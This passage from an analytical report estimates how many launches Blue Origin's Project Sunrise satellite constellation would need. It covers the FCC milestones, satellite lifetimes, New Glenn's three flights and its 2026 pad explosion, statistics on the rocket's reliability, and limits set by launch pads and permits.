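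Blue Origin could avoid most of this waste by sending the leftover satellites to the next plane. Raising a satellite's orbit by 10 km and adjusting its tilt to match takes a velocity change of only about 10 meters per second, because the planes are nearly parallel.

Altitude makes a bigger difference. With three tonnes set aside for the dispenser, the earlier estimates imply that a 7×2 could carry 17 two-tonne satellites to 500 km but only 13 to 1,800 km. Filling a plane of 300 would take 18 launches at 500 km and 24 at 1,800 km. The higher planes are in sunlight all year, so Blue Origin would have to decide whether the extra computing time is worth a third more launches.

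Parallel planes also limit how often Blue Origin can launch from each coast. A rocket has to lift off when the Earth's rotation carries its launch site beneath the target plane. All of Project Sunrise's planes face the Sun in the same way, so this happens at about the same time of day for each of them. Rockets bound for polar orbits from Florida or California fly south over the ocean, so each coast gets one good opportunity a day. The Earth turns a quarter of a degree each minute, and correcting for a minute's delay takes a velocity change of about 30 meters per second. To launch more than once a day from the same coast, Blue Origin would need several pads and would have to launch the rockets within minutes of each other, or give up some payload to widen the window.

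## How many launches a year the constellation would need

To meet the FCC's six- and nine-year milestones, Blue Origin would have to launch between 43 and 573 times a year, depending on how many satellites each rocket carries and which half of the constellation it is building. Keeping the finished constellation at full size would probably take more launches a year than building it, because satellites that last five years need replacing faster than the milestones require Blue Origin to deploy them.

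Batches of 15, 48 and 100 satellites per launch cover most of the plausible range. The 7×2 could carry 15 two-tonne satellites, Amazon plans to launch 48 of its much lighter internet satellites at a time, and a 9×4 that performs very well could carry 100 half-tonne satellites.

### The pace the milestones require

The constellation requires 4,300 satellites a year for the first six years and 8,600 a year for the next three. Dividing these figures by the number of satellites per launch gives the number of launches needed each year.

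| Batch size | Launches for all 51,600 | Launches a year, first six years | Launches a year, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,440 | 287 | 573 |
| 48 | 1,075 | 90 | 179 |
| 100 | 516 | 43 | 86 |

In the last three years of deployment, Blue Origin would have to launch every 15 hours if each rocket carried 15 satellites, every two days if it carried 48, or every four days if it carried 100. For comparison, SpaceX flew more than 120 Falcon 9 missions for its internet constellation in 2025, according to Starlink. Those flights carried more than 3,000 satellites, according to Alta Grove's *Starlink*. Blue Origin would need to launch nearly three times as many satellites a year.

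The table shows a best case in which every launch succeeds, launches begin on the day the FCC grants the license, and every satellite is still working at the deadline.

### Failed launches

The cadence needed to allow for failures is the failure-free cadence divided by the success rate. If 95% of launches succeed, the first-half cadence rises from 287 to 302 launches a year with batches of 15, from 90 to 94 with batches of 48, and from 43 to 45 with batches of 100. If 90% succeed, it rises to 319, 100 and 48, respectively.

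SpaceX's Falcon rockets have had a success rate above 99% since 2023, according to a translated summary of the company's prospectus published by ChainCatcher. At that rate, failures add only about 1% to the number of launches, but New Glenn has a much shorter record.

Some satellites also fail soon after a successful launch. *On the Anthropogenic and Natural Injection of Matter into Earth's Atmosphere* (2020) assumes that 5% of constellation satellites need replacing for this reason, because three of the first 60 Starlink satellites did not seem to work properly. That sample is small, and SpaceX has had years to improve since. If Blue Origin lost 5% of its launches and 5% of the satellites that reached orbit, it would have to launch about 28,600 satellites to have 25,800 working.

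The bigger problem with failures is the delay they cause. After a failed launch, a company normally stops flying the rocket until it understands what went wrong, and dividing by the success rate doesn't account for that pause. If 99% of New Glenn launches succeed and each failure stops flights for a month, then with 15 satellites per launch, Blue Origin would have about six failures a year in the last three years of the build and would be grounded nearly half the time. To average 573 successful launches a year, it would have to launch at a rate of about 1,120 a year when it wasn't grounded. With 100 satellites per launch, it would have less than one failure a year, and the pauses would raise the required rate only from 86 to about 94 launches a year.

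If each launch carried only a small batch of satellites, Blue Origin would need more launches, and each one would have to be more reliable for the schedule to work.

### What a slow start costs

The table below shows the cadence Blue Origin would need to meet the first milestone if design and testing delayed its first launch.

| First launch | Batches of 15 | Batches of 48 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
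| Immediately after the grant | 287 a year | 90 a year | 43 a year |
| 2 years after | 430 a year | 134 a year | 65 a year |
| 3 years after | 573 a year | 179 a year | 86 a year |
| 4 years after | 860 a year | 269 a year | 129 a year |

Even these numbers are too low for a real program, because they assume that Blue Origin launches at full speed from the start. If the launch rate instead grows steadily from zero, it has to peak at twice the average. After a two-year delay, the company would have to be launching at a rate of 12,900 satellites a year by the deadline. That is 860, 269 or 129 launches a year for the three batch sizes, the same rate it would need if it waited four years and then started at full speed.

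Amazon, for example, told the FCC that schedule delays and scrubbed launches had set back its internet constellation, with some first launches happening years after their original dates, according to RCR Wireless' *Amazon seeks more time to launch Leo, SpaceX objects*. It could not deploy half the constellation by its July 2026 deadline and asked for 24 more months. In March, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said Amazon would fall roughly 1,000 satellites short, according to Via Satellite's *Amazon’s Petition to Deny SpaceX Orbital Data Constellation Draws Criticism* (2026).

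Amazon had booked several kinds of rocket, so a problem with one did not have to stop launches on the others. If Blue Origin relied on New Glenn alone, a problem with that rocket could stop all its launches.

### How long a satellite lasts

A satellite's design life is the number of years it is built to work. Blue Origin does not give a design life for the Project Sunrise satellites in the main text of its application.

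SpaceNews reports that Blue Origin promised to bring its Project Sunrise satellites down within five years of the end of their lives. That matches the limit in the FCC's *Second Report and Order*, which replaced an older 25-year guideline. The limit covers only how long a dead satellite may stay in orbit, though it is easy to mistake for a design life.

Five years is still a sensible assumption for satellite life, mainly because of Starlink. Forrester (2025), in *Starlink de-orbits 472 satellites*, gives an orbital life of around five years for SpaceX's satellites. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere*, the short life is partly a choice, since it lets SpaceX introduce newer versions at about the time the old ones run out of fuel. SpaceX assumes a useful life of three to five years in its accounts.

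Many Starlink satellites do not last five years. In a status report to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) listed 415 satellites that began their descent between December 2025 and May 2026, and 210 of them had been in service for less than that. On March 8 alone, SpaceX started bringing down 46 satellites, 45 of which had served less than five years. Not all of the retired satellites had broken. SpaceX says it retires satellites based on long-term reliability forecasts and may remove a considerable number that would never have failed.

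Those 415 retirements are equivalent to about 830 a year, or 8% of the 10,020 Starlink satellites that Scientific American counted in orbit in March 2026. Retirements lag years behind launches in a growing constellation, so this rate does not mean that a Starlink satellite lasts 12 years. SpaceX launched much of the fleet recently, and the 3,000 or so satellites from 2025 will not turn five until 2030.

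Retirements are also uneven. PC Magazine's *Mass Burn* (2025) reports that SpaceX brought down 73 satellites in the six months before December 2024 and 472 in the next six. The number fell to 218 in the second half of 2025, when the astronomer Jonathan McDowell said SpaceX had "largely completed the mass retirement of the older satellites," quoted in Geo News' *SpaceX reports big drop in Starlink satellite de-orbits in 2025*. In the following six months, 260 satellites burned up and 415 started down, many of which were still descending at the end of May.

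The chips are another reason to expect the satellites to have short lives. On the ground, companies scrap working chips because newer ones make better use of the same electricity and floor space. In 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Technicians can't swap the chips in an orbiting satellite, so upgrading them would require launching a new one.

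This argument is weaker in orbit, because an old satellite has its own solar panels, and switching it off does not free that power for a newer one. As long as Blue Origin has fewer than 51,600 satellites, it has little reason to retire one that works. Once the constellation is full, the case for replacing old satellites becomes much stronger, because each one takes up a licensed place that a better one could fill.

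Project Sunrise satellites might last longer than Starlink's because most would fly higher, where they would need less fuel to counter air drag. The first Iridium communications satellites, at about 780 km, were designed to last five to eight years, and many worked for nearly two decades. But radiation gets worse toward 1,800 km, and Iridium's satellites did not carry data-center chips drawing thousands of watts.

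### Replacing a full constellation

If each satellite lasts five years, Blue Origin would have to replace a fifth of the 51,600 satellites, or 10,320, every year to keep the constellation full. That would take 688 launches a year at 15 satellites per launch, 215 at 48 per launch, or about 103 at 100 per launch.

These rates are 20% higher than those for the last three years of the build. The milestones give Blue Origin nine years to launch all 51,600 satellites, but if each satellite lasts five years, the whole constellation has to be replaced every five years.

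Amazon Leo (2026) made the same calculation when it asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's million-satellite data center. It assumed five-year lives and found that SpaceX would need 200,000 replacements a year, more than 44 times the 4,526 satellites launched worldwide in 2025. Assuming the same five-year life, Project Sunrise would need about 2.3 times the 2025 total every year just to stay the same size. Counting satellites is a crude way to compare launch capacity because it ignores their mass. It probably understates the difficulty of Project Sunrise, since data-center satellites are likely to be heavier than most.

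At 15 satellites per launch, Blue Origin would have to use 688 launch windows a year. One good window a day from each coast makes 730, which would leave almost no allowance for bad weather.

Early failures push the numbers higher. The 210 early retirements in SpaceX's report amount to about 4% of the Starlink fleet a year. If Project Sunrise lost satellites at that rate and retired the survivors at five years, the average working life would be

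(1 − e^(−0.04 × 5)) / 0.04 ≈ 4.5 years

Blue Origin would then need about 11,400 replacements a year, or 759, 237 or 114 launches.

Replacements also have to reach the right orbital planes at the right time, which a yearly average doesn't capture. Launching them one by one would be quick but expensive. *Optimal Satellite Constellation Spare Strategy Using Multi-Echelon Inventory Control* (2018) put the cost per satellite of a plan by OneWeb, an internet constellation, to launch single replacements on a small rocket at about seven times that of a normal launch. Operators therefore have a strong reason to wait until they can fill a rocket.

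An orbital plane of 300 satellites loses 60 a year, so it would need a full load from a large rocket carrying 100 only every 20 months. Just before each delivery, a third of its satellites would be missing. Blue Origin could instead split each load among five neighboring planes, so that each got 20 satellites every four months.

Another option is to keep spares in orbit. *Spare Strategy Analysis and Design for Mega Satellite Constellations Using Markov Chain* (2025) describes managing spares like warehouse stock, with the operator ordering more when the supply falls to a set level and refilling it to another. The paper's own model also includes spares that wait in parking orbits until an orbital plane needs them. Blue Origin would have to launch more satellites at the start, but a data center may not need many spares, because losing a satellite would mostly mean a little less computing, whereas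 a gap in an internet constellation can cut off customers on the ground.

### The ceiling on fleet size

A given cadence can support only so many satellites. Once the first ones reach the end of their lives, each new launch only replaces an old one, and the fleet stops growing. Its maximum size is

fleet size = launches a year × batch size × life in years

If Blue Origin launched 24 times a year with 48 satellites each time, and each satellite worked for five years, the fleet would never exceed 5,760 satellites, about 11% of Project Sunrise. It would grow by 1,152 satellites a year and reach 5,760 at the end of year five. From year six on, each year's 1,152 new satellites would only replace the 1,152 launched five years earlier.

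The same 24 launches a year could support at most 1,800 satellites in batches of 15, or 12,000 in batches of 100. Launch failures would reduce the maximum in proportion. With batches of 48 and a 95% success rate, 24 launches a year would support 5,472 satellites.

The ceiling could also cause Blue Origin to miss the year-six milestone of 25,800 satellites. At an average of 4,300 launched a year, a fleet of satellites that each last five years would level off at 21,500. If the FCC counts only satellites still working at the deadline, the company would have to launch 5,160 a year for the last five of those six years. That would raise the minimum for the first half of the constellation from 287, 90 and 43 launches a year to 344, 108 and 52.

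### Launching later to waste less

The same effect makes a steady nine-year build wasteful. To have 51,600 satellites working at year nine, Blue Origin would need to launch 10,320 a year. At that rate from the start, it would launch 92,880 satellites in all, and the 41,280 from the first four years would have retired before the deadline. This would take 6,192 launches instead of 3,440 with batches of 15, 1,935 instead of 1,075 with batches of 48, and 929 instead of 516 with batches of 100.

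Those early satellites would do useful work before they retired, but they would not help Blue Origin reach 51,600 satellites.

Starting later avoids most of the extra launches without raising the annual launch rate. If Blue Origin waited three and a half years and then launched 10,320 satellites a year, it would have 25,800 in orbit at year six and 51,600 working at year nine. It would launch 56,760 satellites in total, only 5,160 more than the minimum. But it would have to go immediately from no launches to 688, 215 or 103 a year. A real program needs years to raise its launch rate, and some of the satellites it launches during that buildup will retire before the constellation is complete.

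If Blue Origin rushed to launch 12,900 satellites a year to catch up before the first milestone, those satellites would wear out at the same rate five years later. The company would then have to launch replacements just as quickly or let the constellation shrink for a while.

The FCC's new 14-year schedule would give Blue Origin more time to develop the satellites and expand its launch operations. But if each satellite lasts five years, the company would still need to reach 10,320 satellites launched a year to have all 51,600 working at once. At an even pace of about 3,690 a year, the fleet would level off at about 18,400 and miss the 25,800 due at year 12.

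### If the satellites last eight or ten years

Longer lives reduce the replacement cadence in direct proportion.

| Satellite life | Replacements a year | Launches a year, batches of 15 / 48 / 100 | Satellites launched in a steady nine-year build | Fleet supported by 24 launches of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10,320 | 688 / 215 / 103 | 92,880 | 5,760 |
| 8 years | 6,450 | 430 / 134 / 65 | 58,050 | 9,216 |
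| 10 years | 5,160 | 344 / 108 / 52 | 51,600 | 11,520 |

If each satellite lasted ten years, none would need replacing before the nine-year deadline. Blue Origin would need to launch about 5,730 satellites a year at a steady pace to meet that deadline, then slightly fewer each year to replace those that retire. Even with ten-year lives, 24 launches a year carrying 48 satellites each would sustain less than a quarter of the full constellation.

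Longer-lived satellites may also be heavier, since they need more fuel, shielding and backup parts. If the extra five years raised each satellite's weight from two tonnes to three, a 7×2 with 30 usable tonnes would carry 10 satellites instead of 15. Blue Origin would then need 516 launches a year, a cut of 25% instead of 50%. If the weight doubled, the longer life would not reduce the number of launches.

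The chips would also be older. In a constellation that replaces its satellites at a steady rate, the average age is half the design life, so the average chip would be five years old instead of two and a half. Blue Origin would get less computing from the same number of satellites, and how much less depends on how quickly chips improve.

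## New Glenn's flight record

New Glenn has flown three times, twice in 2025 and once in 2026. Two of those flights put their payloads where Blue Origin intended. Even with 100 satellites on every rocket, Project Sunrise would need 43 launches a year to meet the FCC's six-year milestone.

| Flight | Date | Payload | Orbit | Outcome | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NG-1 | January 16, 2025 | Prototype of Blue Origin's Blue Ring spacecraft | 2,400 by 19,300 km | Success | Lost |
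| NG-2 | November 13, 2025 | NASA's two ESCAPADE Mars probes | Toward a waiting point about 1.5 million km from Earth | Success | Landed |
| NG-3 | April 19, 2026 | AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird 7 | 265 by 465 km, instead of a 460 km circle | Failure | Landed after its second flight |

New Glenn has flown three times, each time as a 7×2 rocket from Launch Complex 36 at Cape Canaveral. The rocket for the fourth flight exploded there during a ground test in May 2026, and New Glenn has not flown since.

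### Three flights in 15 months

NG-1 reached orbit 13 minutes after liftoff (Fortune, 2025). The Blue Ring prototype stayed attached to the upper stage for a planned six-hour test. In a post quoted by NASASpaceflight (2025), Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, said the stage came within 1% of its target orbit. The booster failed to land on its platform in the Atlantic.

The second flight came 301 days later, although Blue Origin had test-fired its upper stage in April 2025, almost seven months before launch. The rocket carried the two ESCAPADE probes, which together weighed 1,070 kg. This time the booster landed, and the upper stage sent the probes to a region beyond the Moon's orbit to wait for the right time to leave for Mars.

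Blue Origin flew the same booster again 157 days later on NG-3, and it landed a second time. Ars Technica's *Blue Origin's rocket reuse achievement marred by upper stage failure* (2026) describes this as the company's first successful reuse of an orbital-class booster. The upper stage had to fire twice to deliver the 6.1-tonne BlueBird 7 satellite, but one of the stage's two engines produced too little thrust on the second burn.

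That left the satellite in a lopsided orbit with a low point of about 265 km. BlueBird 7 separated and powered on, but its electric thrusters were too weak to rescue it from that height, according to The Space Review, and AST SpaceMobile gave it up. Project Sunrise would run the same risk if Blue Origin released its satellites at a low altitude to carry more per launch. Blue Origin might then lose a whole batch if the rocket fell modestly short of its planned orbit.

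The FAA grounded New Glenn and required Blue Origin to investigate. The final report identified the cause as a leak of extremely cold fluid that froze a hydraulic line, according to the FAA statement in isstracker.pl's *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure*. Blue Origin listed nine corrective actions, which the FAA did not disclose. The agency cleared the rocket on May 22, 33 days after the launch, which is close to the one-month pause assumed earlier for each failure.

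### The explosion of May 28, 2026

Six days after the clearance, Blue Origin was preparing to launch 48 Amazon internet satellites as soon as June 4. On the evening of May 28 it ran a hotfire, also called a static fire, in which a crew fuels the rocket, holds it down on the pad and briefly fires the engines. New Glenn had passed a hotfire before its first flight. In that test, all seven booster engines ran for 24 seconds, including 13 seconds at full thrust, according to Blue Origin.

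This time the rocket exploded, destroying a new booster and the fueled upper stage on top of it. It may have been the most powerful rocket explosion since a Soviet N1 moon rocket fell back onto its pad in 1969. Nobody was hurt, and the Amazon satellites were not on board.

It also severely damaged the only pad New Glenn could fly from. According to Limp's posts, collected in Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), the large support tower needed repairs, but the water tower and the oxygen, hydrogen and natural gas tanks were in good shape. New tanks would have taken a long time to get. Three upper stages and the booster from the second and third flights also survived in a nearby building.

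The explosion wrecked the machine that carried the rocket to the pad and stood it upright. Blue Origin had already planned to stop using that machine, so it rebuilt the pad around a crane instead of ordering a replacement.

On June 30 Limp said early analysis pointed to the rear of the booster. On August 5 he traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one of the BE-4 engines, which burn liquefied natural gas with liquid oxygen. Investigators had recovered and inspected the hardware, then tested valves and whole engines.

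Blue Origin's fix was a set of small valve changes that it could retrofit to existing engines, with the new parts ready by the end of August. Limp did not explain how the valve had failed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the fix. The company was still checking other possible causes.

The fault also affected Vulcan, a United Launch Alliance (ULA) rocket that uses two BE-4s. Blue Origin agreed to modify those engines as well, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026). Vulcan was already grounded because of an unrelated problem with its solid-fuel boosters. But because the two rockets share an engine, booking both gives a satellite operator less protection than it might appear to.

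### The slip to January 2027

Limp promised on June 1 that New Glenn would fly again before the end of 2026. Industry sources had suggested that repairs or an alternative pad could take more than a year, and SpaceX veterans who had dealt with a similar explosion in 2016 thought his schedule was unrealistic.

They were right about the deadline, but perhaps only narrowly. *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base* (Bower, 2026) reports that the company had rebuilt and restacked the tower by October 26. That month Bezos still expected a flight in December. On November 4 Limp told employees that the flight would be in January 2027, blaming delays at the pad, due in part to bad summer weather. *蓝色起源新格伦火箭复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays CNBC's reporting, cites an unnamed source who put the new date about 10 days after the old one.

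The date may have moved again since. Galluccio (2026) reports in *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* that in late November an air-traffic planning system provisionally listed the flight for no earlier than January 22 and the next mission for February 20. If the old target was in December, a 10-day delay would have ended by about January 10, so January 22 suggests a further slip of roughly two weeks or more.

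Lausson (2026) reported in *1 004 secondes de feu* on December 4 that an upper-stage engine had run on a test stand for 1,004 seconds, almost 17 minutes, while the rocket remained grounded. The test is good evidence of the engine's endurance but weaker evidence about the fault on NG-3, which arose before the engines restarted in space. A continuous run on the ground also does not reproduce a restart after a coast in orbit.

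A launch on January 22 would come 239 days after the explosion and 278 days after NG-3. In the last three years of a minimum-pace build, Blue Origin would have to launch 8,600 satellites a year, so a 239-day stoppage would put it about 5,600 satellites behind, or 11% of the constellation. A second pad would reduce the delay from an accident like this one, but not from an engine fault that grounded every New Glenn.

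### Forecasts and results

Blue Origin has repeatedly expected New Glenn to fly sooner than it did. In September 2024, for example, the company's *New Glenn Completes Second Stage Hotfire* gave November as the date of the first flight.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First flight in November 2024 | January 16, 2025 |
| June 2025 | Second flight no earlier than August 15, 2025 | November 13, 2025 |
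| May 2026 | Fourth flight as soon as June 4, 2026 | Rocket exploded on May 28 |
| June 1, 2026 | Return to flight by the end of 2026 | Moved to January 2027 |
| October 2026 | Return to flight in December 2026 | Moved to January 2027 |
| November 4, 2026 | Return to flight in January 2027 | Provisionally January 22 |

The delays before New Glenn's first two flights lasted months, which is normal for a new rocket, but they had a disproportionate effect on the yearly launch total. When a company flies only a few times a year, a three-month delay can reduce that year's total by one launch, and an accident can prevent the remaining launches. NG-3 was New Glenn's only launch of 2026, and The Space Review noted that its failure came just as Blue Origin was planning to launch more often.

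If the next flight leaves on January 22, New Glenn will have gone 736 days between its first launch and its fourth, an average of 245 days between launches, or about 1.5 launches a year. The launch rate needed for the first half of Project Sunrise is 29 times that with 100 satellites per launch, 60 times with 48 and about 190 times with 15.

The average is a little unfair to Blue Origin because the gaps between launches were shrinking before the explosion. They fell from 301 days to 157, and a launch on June 4 would have made the next gap 46 days, even with a month lost to the FAA investigation. The company also kept building rocket stages while the pad was out of service, so it may not have to wait for new stages when flights resume.

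Public schedules now list eight New Glenn launches for 2027, four of them in the first quarter. The air-traffic dates for the first two, January 22 and February 20, already make four by the end of March difficult. If launches continued at that 29-day spacing, the third would come around March 21 and the fourth in April. Even that spacing would be less than a fifth of New Glenn's shortest gap between launches so far.

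In October 2026, Blue Origin announced investments in Florida meant to support several flights a week by the end of the decade, 凤凰网 reports. Two flights a week would be 104 a year, about 70 times the average rate so far. That would be enough to launch the first half of Project Sunrise in batches of 48 or 100 satellites, but not in batches of 15.

### What three flights can show about reliability

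New Glenn's success rate is two in three, or 67%, but the true chance that a launch succeeds could be far from that. If each launch succeeds independently with the same probability, *p*, a standard 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* that would make the actual record very unlikely.

New Glenn's flight record is compatible with any success rate *p* from about 9% to about 99%. At lower rates, two or more successes in three launches would be surprising, since the chance of that, 3*p*² − 2*p*³, falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 9%. At higher rates, even one failure would be surprising, since the chance of at least one, 1 − *p*³, falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 99%.

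That range includes the 90% and 95% success rates assumed earlier. A rocket that succeeds 95% of the time would have at least one failure in its first three flights about 14% of the time. For a 99% reliable rocket, the figure is 3%, so New Glenn is unlikely to have been that reliable at first, although it could become so later.

A satellite owner could reasonably not count the explosion as a failure, since it happened before launch and destroyed no satellites. But it hurt Blue Origin's ability to keep a schedule much more than the failure in flight did. Counting it as a failed fourth attempt gives two successes in four and a range of about 7% to 93%, which excludes the 95% rate.

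It would take many more flights to raise the low end of the range much. Blue Origin would need 43 more successes in a row to establish with 95% confidence that New Glenn's success rate is above 90%, or 90 in a row to establish that it is above 95%. At 1.5 launches a year, either streak would take decades, but at the pace Project Sunrise requires, it would take about a year or less in most of the cases considered here. Blue Origin would have to build up to that pace before it knew whether the rocket was reliable enough to sustain it.

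The calculation also treats launches as identical trials, which they are not. Blue Origin slightly raised the upper-stage engines' thrust after the first flight, made changes after the third and has now altered the booster engines' valves. Each fix should make the failure it addresses less likely, but heavier payloads, more heavily reused boosters and faster work between launches could cause new ones. The 7×2's record would also be only a partial guide to the larger 9×4.

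New Glenn's booster has seven engines, so each one must be very reliable. If *q* is the chance that an engine fails badly enough to destroy the rocket, the chance of avoiding such a failure on a launch is (1 − *q*)^7. To keep that chance at 99% or higher, *q* must be no more than about one in 700. The three successful ascents provide only 21 engine runs, far too few to show whether the engines are that reliable.

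The evidence on booster reuse is just as limited. Two of three landing attempts succeeded, which gives the same 9%-to-99% range, and only one booster has flown twice. The two consecutive landings are encouraging, but they do not show how many flights a booster can make before it wears out.

### The heaviest payload so far

BlueBird 7, the heaviest satellite New Glenn has carried, weighed 6.1 tonnes and did not reach its intended orbit. Its mass was about 14% of the 45 tonnes Blue Origin quotes for the 7×2. Amazon's planned load of 27 tonnes is 4.4 times as heavy as BlueBird 7, and the 30 tonnes assumed for a mature 7×2 is almost five times as heavy.

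The two ESCAPADE probes, at 1,070 kg together, are the heaviest payload with a published weight that New Glenn has delivered successfully. That weight is not directly comparable with the rocket's 45-tonne capacity to low orbit, because the probes were going much farther. But it is still light for New Glenn. Luxembourg Space Agency's *Blue Origin* gives the 7×2 a capacity of 13 tonnes to geostationary transfer orbit, the elongated path satellites take toward an altitude of about 36,000 km.

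A full load would leave New Glenn less spare performance for landing the booster or making up for a small shortfall in thrust. Heavy payloads also put different forces on the upper stage and the adapter that holds them. Blue Origin can test much of this on the ground, but it has not yet shown in flight that the rocket can handle a full load.

New Glenn has never released a large batch of satellites. It has released three spacecraft in total, the two ESCAPADE probes and BlueBird 7, while a constellation launch would have to release between 15 and 100 satellites without collisions. None of its flights went to a sun-synchronous orbit. The first New Glenn mission publicly listed for one is Google's Suncatcher launch in early 2029.

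The return flight is due to carry a single Blue Ring spacecraft for Blue Origin, so it will not settle these questions. The schedule for early 2027 also includes a 21.7-tonne lunar lander and the first 48 Amazon satellites. Launching the lander would show whether New Glenn can lift a heavy payload, and the Amazon flight would be its first attempt at the kind of launch Project Sunrise would need.

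## What limits how often New Glenn can fly

Blue Origin has never launched New Glenn more than twice in a year, though it has often planned more. Around the first flight in January 2025, Limp expected six to eight launches that year, according to Fortune (2026), but the company managed two. That November, his goal for 2026 was 12 to 24 launches, according to Behind the Black's *Blue Origin targeting from 12 to 24 New Glenn launches in 2026*. By April he was hoping for 8 to 12, but New Glenn flew once.

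A rate of about 100 launches a year is a useful benchmark for what would have to change. It is close to Blue Origin's goal for the end of the decade and, with 48 satellites per launch, would just meet the pace required for the first half of Project Sunrise.

| Limit | Latest figure | Blue Origin's plan | Needed for 100 launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pads | One, under repair | At least two in Florida and one in California | Two, each launching about once a week |
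| Environmental approval | 12 launches a year | 50 a year from the same pad | 50 a year from each of two pads |
| Upper stages | About 12 a year in late 2025 | Up to 150 a year | 100 a year |
| Upper-stage engines | About 24 a year, implied by stage output | Up to 600 a year, implied by the new factory | 200 to 400 a year |
| Boosters | One that has flown | At least 25 flights from each | About nine in use, if each flies monthly |
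| Landing ships | One | Three | Three, if a round trip takes 10 days |

Money is probably not the main obstacle. On December 7, 2026, Blue Origin announced it had raised more than $10 billion from investors, partly to increase New Glenn's launch rate, according to GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026). The company also intends to spend some of the money on TeraWave and Project Sunrise, but it gave no breakdown.

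### Getting a rocket on and off the pad

New Glenn's only completed pad is LC-36A at Cape Canaveral, which Blue Origin is rebuilding after the May explosion. The company is also building LC-36B at the same site for the larger 9×4. In October it announced more pads in Florida without giving their locations. Slashdot's *Blue Origin Announces $330M Upgrades to Rocket Facilities* (2026), quoting CNBC, gives the number as "two more launch and landing pads." That wording is ambiguous, since New Glenn lands on a ship and Blue Origin announced two new landing ships on the same day.

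Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026) describes how crews will prepare a rocket at the rebuilt pad. They will still join the two stages horizontally in a nearby building. A crane will then lift the rocket upright onto the launch table, where workers will connect it to the tower. The same crane will hoist the satellites on top, already sealed in the nose cone. Crews will have to move the crane away before launch.

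Blue Origin took this method from its plans for the 9×4, so both pads can use nearly the same procedure. Crews could move between them, and lessons from one would apply to the other. But attaching the satellites now takes up time on the pad, and strong winds can stop crane lifts.

At 100 launches a year from two pads, each pad would need to support a launch every 7.3 days. In that time, crews would have to raise the rocket, attach the satellites, fuel and launch it, then inspect and repair the pad. The shortest gap between New Glenn launches so far is 157 days. Much of that gap had nothing to do with the pad, so it does not show how often LC-36A could support a launch, but nobody has yet shown that it could do so every week.

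Blue Origin has begun moving some work away from the launch pad. On December 4 it reported a successful acceptance test of an upper stage at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. GeekRadar points out that testing stages there leaves the pad free for launches. But if every upper stage went through a single test stand, 100 launches a year would allow less than four days to bring in, fire and remove each one.

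Building more pads would ease the schedule, but not quickly. Every new pad needs its own propellant tanks, which Limp called "very long lead items," as quoted in Ars Technica's *Blue Origin has set a very aggressive return-to-flight timeline* (2026). Launches from one pad may also interrupt work at another on the same site, because crews normally leave the surrounding area while a rocket is fueled and ready to fly.

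### Which pads can reach the constellation's orbits

Cape Canaveral is a poor place to launch Project Sunrise. Rockets launched there usually head between northeast and southeast over the Atlantic, toward orbits tilted about 28 to 57 degrees to the equator, but Project Sunrise needs tilts of 97 to 104 degrees.

The direction a rocket must fly depends on the orbit's tilt *i* and the latitude of the pad:

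sin(heading) = cos *i* / cos(latitude)

From LC-36, at 28.5 degrees north, the required southbound heading is 188 to 196 degrees, slightly west of due south. A rocket flying straight along that heading would pass over the cities of southeastern Florida, so it has to fly south-southeast over the water first, then turn west once it has cleared the coast, a maneuver called a dogleg. SpaceX has flown polar missions from Florida this way since August 2020, so the route is practical, but turning uses fuel.

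A rough estimate of the loss starts with a rocket that heads 158 degrees until it is moving at 2 to 3 km per second, and then has to reach an orbital speed of 7.7 km per second on a heading of 190 degrees. The extra velocity needed is

Δ*v* = √(*v*₁² + *v*₂² − 2*v*₁*v*₂ cos 32°) − (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

where *v*₁ is the speed at the turn and *v*₂ the final speed. This gives 0.4 km per second for an early turn and 0.7 for a late one. By the earlier payload formula, a 7×2 that could carry 33 tonnes to 1,150 km without the turn could carry only 26 to 29 with it. After subtracting three tonnes for the dispenser, the batch falls from 15 two-tonne satellites to 11 or 12. The full constellation would then need 4,300 to 4,700 launches instead of 3,440.

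Vandenberg Space Force Base in California avoids this problem because it has open ocean to the south. In April 2026 the US Space Force chose Blue Origin for final discussions about developing Space Launch Complex 14 (SLC-14), at the base's southern end. SLC-14 is the pad best suited to Project Sunrise, but it is also the furthest from being ready. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026) describes it as an undeveloped site that needs a full environmental review before major work can begin.

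Blue Origin would also have to get its rockets there from Florida. The stages are 7 m wide, too wide for ordinary roads, so the practical route is by ship through the Panama Canal, which would take more than two weeks at 10 knots. Boosters could stay in California between flights, but every launch would need another upper stage, and the base would need its own landing ship in the Pacific.

### Permission to launch

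The FAA's environmental approval allows up to 12 New Glenn launches a year. Blue Origin gave that number as its expectation in its application, according to *How Important Is Blue Origin's Second New Glenn Launch?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Blue Origin has asked to raise the limit to 50 at LC-36A. The FAA took public comments until October 30, and the increase was still a proposal in early December.

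At 48 satellites per launch, twelve launches a year would deploy 576 satellites and fifty would deploy 2,400. If each satellite lasted five years, the higher limit could sustain at most 12,000 satellites. That is less than a quarter of Project Sunrise, even if every launch from LC-36A were used for it.

It appears regulators would eventually accept a cap higher than 50. In 2025 SpaceX got clearance for up to 120 Falcon 9 launches a year from a single Cape Canaveral pad, according to Spaceflight Now's *Department of the Air Force, FAA clear SpaceX to launch*. The draft environmental assessment came out in March and the approval followed later that year. New Glenn is much larger and has more than twice the thrust, so noise and safety closures could make the same number harder to approve. Still, the precedent suggests an operator with a working pad can raise its limit in months.

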